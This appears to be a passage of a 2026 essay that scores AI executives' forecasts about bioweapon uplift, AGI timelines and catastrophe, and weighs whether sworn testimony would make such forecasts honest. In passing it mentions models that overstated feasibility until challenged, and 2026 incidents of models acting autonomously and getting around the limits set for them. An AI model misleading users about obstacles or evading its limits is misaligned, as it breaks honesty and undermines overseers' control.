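Nobody is known to have carried out a large biological attack with AI's help, but that doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, because AI companies added guardrails and an ability can exist for years before anyone uses it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he would bet against attacks happening the moment they became widely possible. He suggested that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months, though he thought this would be "very flimsy protection to rely on". A fair test has to measure how much a model without safeguards can help a person without much training.

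### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that kind of test between June and August 2025, as Amodei's two years were ending (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI chatbots. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

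The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The comparison group could use Google, so the study also tested the common objection that AI tells people only what they could look up.

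AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

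The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI thought less of its help as the weeks went by.

Amodei's estimate of what AI could do that summer was higher. He wrote in his essay that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The range that Hong and colleagues found includes a doubling but not a tripling. He was summarising different tests, so both estimates could be right.

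The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 AI did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices. It is much weaker evidence about July 2026, when Amodei's third year ended, because models had improved a great deal by then. It also covered only laboratory work, which is one part of an attack.

### How Anthropic classified its own models

The main public evidence for the third year comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse than its earlier models had. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, though it had decided that the previous model did not. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary.

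Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

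On 24 July 2026, the day before Amodei's three years were up, Anthropic treated its new model Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that it differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and did not reach CB-2.

"Treated as" is an important qualification. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, published three weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it had "conservatively" assumed so. The company was deciding which safeguards to apply, so it made sense to assume the worst, but judging whether Amodei was right requires knowing what is probably true.

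The tests behind the decision had mixed results. Anthropic gave specialists a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed and asked them to plan catastrophic scenarios with it. The specialists considered the resulting plans largely feasible. The biologists' median rating of the model's help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

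The same tests suggest that novices would do worse. Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. Until people challenged it, it also told them that real obstacles were not a problem. People who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Because the model still needs an expert to correct it, it hasn't filled in all the missing pieces for a novice.

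Outsiders have little other evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's assessment focuses on experts because the company already treats several models as able to help people with basic training. That focus is reasonable for safety, but it doesn't directly answer the question Amodei raised in 2023.

A reported attempt at misuse doesn't settle whether AI has widened the range of potential attackers either. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that the company stopped someone who wanted Claude's help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. People who apply for research grants usually already have scientific training.

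### Scoring the 2023 forecast

A judge's score depends on which part of Amodei's sentence the judge takes as the prediction:

| Reading of the forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| By July 2026, unguarded AI could significantly help people with basic training make a known weapon | Probably right, mainly on Anthropic's own evidence |
| By July 2026, unguarded AI could supply every missing step | Not shown; the trial points against it for mid-2025 |
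| Many more people would carry out attacks | Wrong, but only his spoken version suggests this reading |
| There was a "substantial risk" of any of these | Impossible to score from one case without a number |

The last reading is the closest to what Amodei said, but it is the least useful for judging his accuracy, because "substantial" could mean many different probabilities and no senator asked which he meant. If he meant 25%, he thought there was a 75% chance that no such ability would appear, and it would still have been reasonable to warn the Senate. If he meant 80%, the lack of clear evidence for the ability should count against him.

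On balance, Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about when AI would provide serious help, but he probably overestimated how complete that help would be. In January 2026, with six months left in the forecast period, he wrote that models were "likely now approaching" the point where someone with a science degree outside biology could use one to go through the whole process, which implies they had not yet reached it. Amodei also says the systems that block weapons-related answers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. That spending is evidence that the company took the forecast seriously, but it doesn't show that the forecast was correct.

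### Dated forecasts about code, agents and general AI

Executives have made many more forecasts in interviews and essays than in testimony. These are among the best known:

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | Wrong |
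| Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | No firm date | Had not arrived by September 2026 |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Right for programming, too early for most other work |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months, and nearly all in a year | September 2025 and March 2026 | About right for Anthropic, too early for the industry |
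| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Depends on what an intern is |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Not due |

*Code.* Amodei made his prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations and didn't say whose code he meant. When the six months were up, he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Google was far short of that. Sundar Pichai had put AI's share of the company's new code at well over 30% that spring. If Amodei meant the whole software industry, as most listeners assumed, he was wrong on the date. But he was right about the trend, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

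The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who used the model to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. One such job can produce far more lines than people write by hand, even if those people still make all the important decisions. Some companies also count suggestions that a programmer accepts while typing, while others count only code that ends up in the product.

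*Agents.* Altman's prediction about agents has the same problem, since he did not say how many agents or how much change would count. In 2025 programmers began handing whole tasks to agents, so he was right about programming. The effect on output was less clear. METR, the research group that later helped assess the Hugging Face attack, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. That result is now out of date because agents have improved, but it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that companies score by asking their own staff.

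Altman said that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and that it might "totally fail" to meet it. He gave no test that an outsider could use to check whether it had. Some interns run other people's experiments, while others also have ideas of their own. By September 2026, AI agents could certainly do the first kind of work. Altman's next target, a "true" automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be easier to judge if OpenAI says beforehand what would count as one.

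Amodei has defined his terms better than most. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a person does, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. A committee could go through these criteria one by one.

Some of Amodei's forecast had come true by late 2026. AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which is one of his examples, and could work unattended for long periods. But if Anthropic had a "country of geniuses" in its data centre, the effects would appear first in its own research, and in September the company wrote that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. It also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its development because of AI.

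METR (2026) spent ten business days testing whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, or whether AI had already done so. Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion. METR was unpaid and drafted the summary of its work, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off.

It would still be unfair to call Amodei's forecasts wrong. In October 2024 he said only that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic was less cautious in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline is now very close. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. He also thought AI might be one to two years from building its successor on its own. Both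 one-to-two-year ranges begin in January 2027.

*General AI.* Musk's forecasts are the easiest to score because he gives dates. He also has a long record of predicting self-driving cars too early. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. In January 2026 he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. He could argue that this holds in some parts of mathematics, but his forecast covered more than mathematics.

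Hassabis has given later dates for years. In 2023 he thought AGI might be a few years away, or perhaps within a decade, and he has since given it about an even chance by 2030. He also defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity to come up with something like general relativity. Musk's wrong forecasts don't make Hassabis the most accurate of the group, because they aren't evidence about what will happen by 2030, and Hassabis's dates could prove too late.

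### Forecasts that were too cautious

Insiders have predicted advances that did not arrive on time, but they have also underestimated AI. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text, not even "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models could answer that kind of question by the end of the year.

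In mid-2022, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years, but it took a few months. Altman may also have underestimated the pace of progress, since he told the Senate in 2025 to expect AGI much sooner than he had suggested in 2023.

The cautious forecasts were about specific abilities, such as passing an exam, while most of the premature ones were about the general state of the world, such as AI that outperforms everyone or agents that change what companies produce. Someone who sees an unreleased model pass a hard test can easily underestimate how long other people will take to build a business around it.

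### Have insiders beaten outsiders?

Other forecasters have been even more cautious about AI than the executives, and several groups have had to bring their dates forward:

| Group | Date and size | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | 2022; 738 people | Year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
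| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023; 2,778 people | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, a prediction platform | 2020; open to anyone | Median date for the first general AI | About 50 years away |
| Metaculus | End of 2024; open to anyone | The same | About 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 2025; 339 experts | Average chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 | 23% |

These answers are hard to compare with one another or with an executive's. Metaculus requires a general AI to assemble a complicated model car, for example, while Amodei's definition of powerful AI doesn't require a body. Small changes in wording can also change the answers by decades. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 2047 for machines that can do every *task*, but 2116 for machines that can do every *occupation*.

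The institute's "rapid" scenario is closest to what Amodei describes. In it, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops cures for cancer. Experts on the panel thought this about as likely as a slow scenario (28%), in which AI remains a useful assistant. Amodei is far more confident that such AI will arrive, seeing a "very strong chance" of it in the next few years, and the outcome will be clear by 2030.

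Some outside forecasts can already be checked. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected a score of about 13%, but the best model got 50%. AI researchers also underestimated progress in programming. In 2022 they thought AI would not write simple Python programs until about 2027, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022.

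The best direct comparison of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One of its questions was the one about the mathematics Olympiad that Ethan Mollick described to British parliamentarians. When the institute later checked four questions about AI progress, it found that the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups were too cautious, though the experts were less so. Across all the questions that had come due, many of them unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

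People close to AI have done somewhat better at predicting how fast it will improve on a test. There is no similar evidence that company heads predict general AI better than outsiders do, and nobody seems to have asked both groups for probabilities on the same questions. Outsiders have moved their dates towards the executives', which counts in the executives' favour, but both groups could still be wrong.

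Company heads also have an advantage in predicting what AI will do over the next few months, but it is not much help with forecasts for 2035. They may have already seen the predicted capability working inside the company, or they may be able to fund the project they are predicting. Amodei wrote that part of his confidence came from seeing how the next few months of models were shaping up.

### How well executives forecast in general

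Finance researchers have studied forecasts from a much larger group of executives than the heads of AI companies. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts by chief financial officers, collected over ten years. Each executive predicted the American stock market's return over the next year and gave a low and a high figure. The return was supposed to have a one-in-ten chance of falling below the low figure and the same chance of exceeding the high one.

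The stock market return fell within the executives' ranges 36% of the time, compared with the 80% expected if they had been well calibrated. Executives who gave overly narrow ranges for the stock market also did so for their own companies' prospects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more.

A later study by Michael Boutros and colleagues, including the same three researchers, followed executives who made repeated forecasts. After the market surprised them, the executives widened their ranges considerably, but the new ranges were still too narrow. They were too sure of their forecasts, but not systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic about the market.

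The stock market is unusually hard to predict, but finance chiefs see its return every year, whereas AI executives have never seen AGI arrive, so there is little reason to expect AI executives to be better calibrated. The research on finance chiefs doesn't show when AGI will arrive, but if a chief executive told a committee that there was an 80% chance of superintelligence between 2028 and 2031, members would be wise to plan for a much wider range, both earlier and later.

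Ben-David, Graham and Harvey were able to show that finance chiefs were overconfident only because they had the chiefs write down numbers. The same kind of study is impossible for AI executives because they habitually say what "could" happen instead of giving numbers.

### Why nobody can check a disaster forecast this way

Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated requires many forecasts. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, counting the days it rained gives some evidence of whether 10% was about right. Whether humanity survives can't be tested repeatedly, and a single result would barely help distinguish between very different estimates.

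Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Taken as exactly 10%, his estimate implies a 90% chance that people will still be here in 2036, while a sceptic who puts the risk at zero is certain of it. If people are still here then, someone who began by trusting the two equally should shift only slightly, to about 53 to 47 in the sceptic's favour.

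Company heads have mostly given figures that can't be scored, even in principle. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, without giving a date or saying what would count. Musk has put the risk of annihilation at around 20%, also without a date. In his 2026 essay Amodei called misaligned AI "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening" but didn't give the probability, and he wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

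There is still some indirect evidence, because most accounts of an AI disaster involve earlier steps that people can observe, such as models acting on their own and getting around the limits set for them. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that truly autonomous AI might be not much more than two to three years away, and the break-ins of summer 2026 fit that timeline quite well. They make one route to disaster more believable, and if Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had found nothing of the kind by now, it would be reasonable to worry less. They don't show how likely it is that a more capable system would kill people, or that its developers would fail to stop it.

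In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified loss of human control. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The respondents clearly had no precise probability in mind, and an executive who gives a figure on the spot at a hearing may not have one either.

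In its forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear connection between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on extinction, so legislators cannot simply trust the extinction forecasts of those with the best short-term records. The AI experts' median estimate was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and months of debate between the two groups barely narrowed the gap.

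## Would an oath make executives' forecasts more honest?

An oath would probably do little to make executives more honest about how likely they think a disaster is, but it could do more to make them honest about what they have read, written or told other people.

The argument for an oath is that chief executives have reasons to give different forecasts to different audiences. Investors want growth, many employees worry about the technology, and senators might regulate it. Under oath, an executive would have to commit to one forecast, and anyone who had heard a different one could accuse the executive of lying.

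Some experimental evidence suggests that an oath could help. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues had people play a game in which they could earn money by lying. Signing a solemn oath beforehand cut lying by half when the instructions called a false statement a lie, but had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. The players knew the truth and only had to decide whether to tell it, but a chief executive asked about superintelligence may not have a settled estimate.

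### When is an opinion a lie?

A witness can lie about a forecast by misstating what they believe. Federal perjury law covers a statement that the witness "does not believe to be true", so an executive who privately thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe but swears that it is 1% has committed perjury, even though nobody knows the real chance. But prosecutors would have to prove what the executive believed on the day of the hearing. Under the main perjury statute, they would also need two witnesses, or one witness and independent corroboration.

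The heads of seven tobacco companies benefited from this difficulty in April 1994. A House subcommittee asked them under oath whether nicotine was addictive, and most prefaced their denials with some version of "I believe." Weeks later, newspapers published leaked files from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, whose top lawyer had called nicotine addictive in a 1963 memo. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but charged none of them. Although the memo was strong evidence of what the company knew, it was much weaker evidence of what its chief executive believed 31 years later.

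In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how an opinion can mislead. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. Investors sued after the government accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its televisions have the best picture because it uses a patented technology, when it has no such technology.

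The Court added that a company's opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is legal may mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer.

An executive who tells a committee "Our research suggests superintelligence is at least ten years away" when the company's research suggests three has made a false statement of fact about the research. If the executive sincerely rejects the research and says only "I think it's at least ten years away", that is a truthful statement of opinion. Leaving out the research could still mislead investors under *Omnicare*, but that part of the ruling interprets a securities statute, and perjury law has no similar rule about omissions.

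*Bronston v. United States* (1973) further protects witnesses who leave things out. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was answering creditors' questions under oath after his company went bankrupt. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied. This was true, but he had also held a personal account in Switzerland for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true, even if he meant it to mislead. It said the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston hadn't answered the question, and should have asked it again.

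An AI executive could do the same. If asked whether the company has an internal estimate of when it will build superintelligence, the executive might say that its researchers disagree widely. A senator with five minutes for questions could easily take that for a no. The federal false-statements law also forbids concealing a material fact, but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) an appeals court held that answering officials' questions doesn't create a duty to disclose everything relevant.

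An oath therefore gives a committee more leverage over some questions than others:

| Question | What would make the answer a lie | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone shown you an internal estimate of when AI will automate your research? | The executive says no but has seen one | Emails, slides, meeting records |
| What date does your plan for buying chips assume? | The plan uses a different date | The plan |
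| Have you given your board or investors a different probability? | The executive says no but has done so | Minutes, recordings |
| What is your probability of human extinction? | The executive privately believes a different figure | A recent private statement of that figure |
| Could AI cause human extinction? | The executive says yes but thinks it impossible, or the reverse | Very little |

Executives can answer even the factual questions with "I don't recall", the answer Jensen Huang fell back on most often in December. But claiming not to remember an estimate is risky if it was in last week's board papers.

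### Do executives exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Executives have reasons to exaggerate their forecasts and reasons to play them down, and an oath could correct either distortion. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, which is good advertising. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some sceptics think AI companies highlight the threat to humanity for this reason. Dire warnings can also lead to rules that established companies can afford to follow and new ones can't. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, calls this regulatory capture. According to the journalist Amrith Ramkumar, Sacks thinks companies like Anthropic make gloomy claims to hype their models and raise money (PBS News Hour, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks*, 2026).

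But an executive who sounds too frightened may alarm customers, invite a ban, or look unhinged. Jacob Coxon thought this pressure to sound calm was the stronger influence. In the posts announcing his resignation, he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard "the same people express fear privately".

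Coxon had little to gain from saying so. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about the executives, because he didn't name them or quote what they said in private.

Other employees have described similar fears. One Anthropic safety researcher wrote that many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", in a post preserved by The Code/X Archive. Such fears date back to at least 2023, when *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic and found that "dread was a dominant theme" in his conversations there (quoted in Willison 2023). He compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable restaurant whose kitchen staff would discuss only food poisoning. His article came out two weeks before Dario Amodei's Senate testimony. But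 a company that invites a reporter in knows that its staff's fears may become public, so a critic could argue that even this dread was publicity.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges that the company speaks more mildly to governments than to the public. He writes that Jack Clark, its head of policy, talks publicly about alignment but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists when he discusses existential risk with officials. Samin offers no evidence for this beyond inviting people to ask the officials. The allegation fits the caution Clark showed before the House China committee in 2025, but nobody has published a record of the private meetings.

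Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some private messages public. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. OpenAI didn't exist yet, which counts against the idea that Altman's fears began as marketing. But even in private, Altman may have tailored his message to Musk, a billionaire who was already afraid of AI and soon helped to fund OpenAI. Musk's complaint accuses him of exploiting that fear.

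Executives' private messages sometimes contain numbers that they avoid in public. In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, he put its chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%." He was willing to write down a probability when he wanted to influence a decision. Nobody can score the forecast, because OpenAI later raised billions of dollars and its resources did change dramatically.

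Amodei said he warned about jobs to give governments and companies time to adapt, and that he was not "trying to be a 'prophet of doom'", according to Huamani (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*. This is plausible, but a sincere belief can also be good for business.

The testimony looks more like understatement than advertising. When Altman was asked in 2023 about his earlier warning of a threat to humanity, he talked about jobs. If executives used disaster forecasts mainly to promote their products, a televised Senate hearing would have been a good place to give one. Marketing may better explain the forecasts made in some interviews and product launches. An oath would help most if it made executives as candid with senators as Coxon says they are with colleagues, but a prosecutor could rarely prove that they had been less candid.

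### What executives may say while selling shares

Securities law already penalizes companies for some of what they say about the future. To sell shares to the general public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes a prospectus that describes the business and its risks.

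American law restricts what the company can say around the sale, so that investors rely on the prospectus rather than hype. Before filing, the company may not offer shares to the general public, and regulators can treat publicity that stirs up interest as an offer. Once it has filed, written offers generally have to meet the rules for a prospectus. If these rules are broken, which is known as "gun-jumping", the SEC can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the whole interview to its prospectus.

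One exception lets a company give bare notice that it plans an offering. Anthropic relied on it in June 2026, when it announced its confidential filing in a few sentences, with no price or number of shares. Another exception lets a company that is not yet public keep releasing ordinary factual information to customers, but doesn't protect its forecasts. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to allow more ordinary communications around offerings, according to Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026).

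These restrictions didn't stop Amodei from warning in September, with Anthropic's filing pending, that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Truthful answers to a congressional committee would also be hard to describe as an attempt to sell shares. But a cautious lawyer could still cite the rules as a reason to give bland answers. This may matter in 2027, since Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's own offering had slipped towards that year.

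Once a company is public, a legal "safe harbour" protects many of its forecasts from shareholders' lawsuits. The company can qualify by labelling a statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what might prove it wrong. Even without those warnings, investors generally have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary of the statute. The usual reason is that investors can compare an established company's past forecasts with its results, and analysts have questioned its managers for years. Buyers in a first sale have much less information, and the sellers have an unusually strong reason to exaggerate.

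According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a company going public can still defend its forecasts under an older doctrine, called "bespeaks caution", if it gave sufficient warnings and did not intend to deceive. But investors can sue the company over a materially false registration statement without proving that it meant to mislead them. Anyone who wilfully includes a false statement faces up to five years in prison, the same maximum as for perjury.

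### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 cover "risk factors", the things that could hurt an investment, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had used only 38 pages to cover its own risk factors.

In its S-1, Anthropic described concerns that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused or weaponised it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

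The company's leaders and staff have been much more specific elsewhere:

| Speaker and audience | Warning | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei to the Senate, July 2023 | Threat to humanity "at least potentially real" | No probability |
| Amodei in public, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25%, no date |
| Amodei in public, September 2026 | AI might be able to lead agents that take over the internet | Within 6–12 months |
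| Evan Hubinger in public, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% within a decade |
| Anthropic to investors, October 2026 | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | None |

These statements don't contradict one another. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of disaster can truthfully say that disaster is possible. Amodei could therefore repeat the prospectus to a committee under oath without retracting anything. But an investor who read only that passage would not learn that the concerned people "within our organization" include the chief executive, or that he has given odds of between 10% and 25%.

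Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the filing "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both are right by their own standards, because the filing goes further in describing the danger than any other company's prospectus, but not as far as Anthropic's own employees have gone.

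The small site The State of AI had predicted that lawyers would turn talk of extinction into warnings about regulation, reputation and liability. Much of the filing reads that way. For example, Anthropic warned that a serious accident with any company's AI could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. But it also kept the reference to humanity. After Hubinger's post, leaving out the staff's fears might have given investors grounds to sue if something went wrong.

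Investors sue when a company fails to mention a danger, and hardly ever because it mentioned too many, so the lawyers who write risk factors list anything that might plausibly happen. A risk factor therefore shows that a company considers a danger worth disclosing, but gives almost no indication of how likely the company thinks the danger is.

The prospectus is more useful on Anthropic's plans. Greg Casar says the company skipped his August question about whether it would pursue self-improving AI without better safeguards, but in October it told investors a good deal about the subject. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Anthropic also warned that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement"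 safety measures. This warning isn't the commitment Casar asked for, but a committee could put both statements to Amodei and ask what he would do if both came true.

Anthropic was more optimistic in the video it made to sell the shares than in its prospectus. Amodei said the company could "create an age of miracles" if it did things right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said it had to manage the risks carefully, so the video doesn't contradict the prospectus.

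Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*), so the safe harbour can now cover its new forecasts. It applies only to investors' lawsuits, and would not protect Amodei from prosecution for lying to a committee.

### What preparation does to an answer

Before a major hearing, a company's lawyers and advisers rehearse the chief executive, often with colleagues playing the legislators. They look for answers that are true, short and consistent with the company's past statements, and they tell the executive not to guess. Some of this preparation helps the committee, because a prepared witness has checked the facts. But a forecast is a kind of guess, so the advice not to guess harms forecasts more than other testimony.

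In April 2018, a photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg had left open on the Senate witness table. They included answers in case senators asked whether he would resign or whether the government should break up Facebook. They also included an instruction not to say that Facebook already did what Europe's new privacy law required. That was sensible legal advice, since the claim might have been false, but it also shows that other people may have chosen much of what an executive seems to say spontaneously.

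A well-prepared AI executive would probably replace "about 25%" with "nobody can know, but we take the risk very seriously". Amodei's safest answer would be to repeat the prospectus, which his lawyers have already checked, because investors and journalists could compare any new figure with it. So he might say less under oath than he already has in interviews.

Documents written before anyone planned a hearing are better evidence of what executives believe than testimony is, because the author was usually trying to inform a colleague or win an argument about what to do, rather than satisfy a senator. Courts make a similar distinction. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about a crash as an ordinary business record because the railway had taken it mainly with litigation in mind.

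Forecasts that a company has used to decide its spending are especially valuable. Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and admits that it could be left paying for equipment it doesn't need. Somebody must have estimated how capable the models would be and how much customers would want them. Those estimates may not mention superintelligence, but they would show what progress the company was willing to bet on.

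Private writing can still be ambiguous. In notes from November 2017, which Musk's lawsuit made public, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman worried about telling Musk that the organisation was committed to remaining a non-profit. If it became a for-profit company three months later, he wrote, "it was a lie". Musk's lawyers treated this as close to a confession, while OpenAI said they had taken the notes out of context. A committee would need to read the surrounding pages and ask the writer about them.

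Congress would also need to ask for companies' internal forecasts early, because once a company expects the request, its lawyers will start advising employees on how to write forecasts, or whether to write them down.

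## What good or harm could come of asking executives for forecasts in public?

A committee can already learn a lot about what AI executives expect from essays that several of them published in 2026, so a hearing is worth holding only if it produces answers that the essays leave out. It probably could. Most of the harms critics expect from a hearing are conjecture, but the objection to putting a single number on the chance of extinction is serious.

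### What the executives have already published

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for "only a year or two longer", or until between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In January he had given it only a "decent chance" within one to two years. His forecast had become firmer, though it now depended on the trends continuing.

Hassabis wrote in July that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for urgent action*. But he also wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that nobody knows for sure what will happen and that even the experts disagree. He recommended "cautious optimism".

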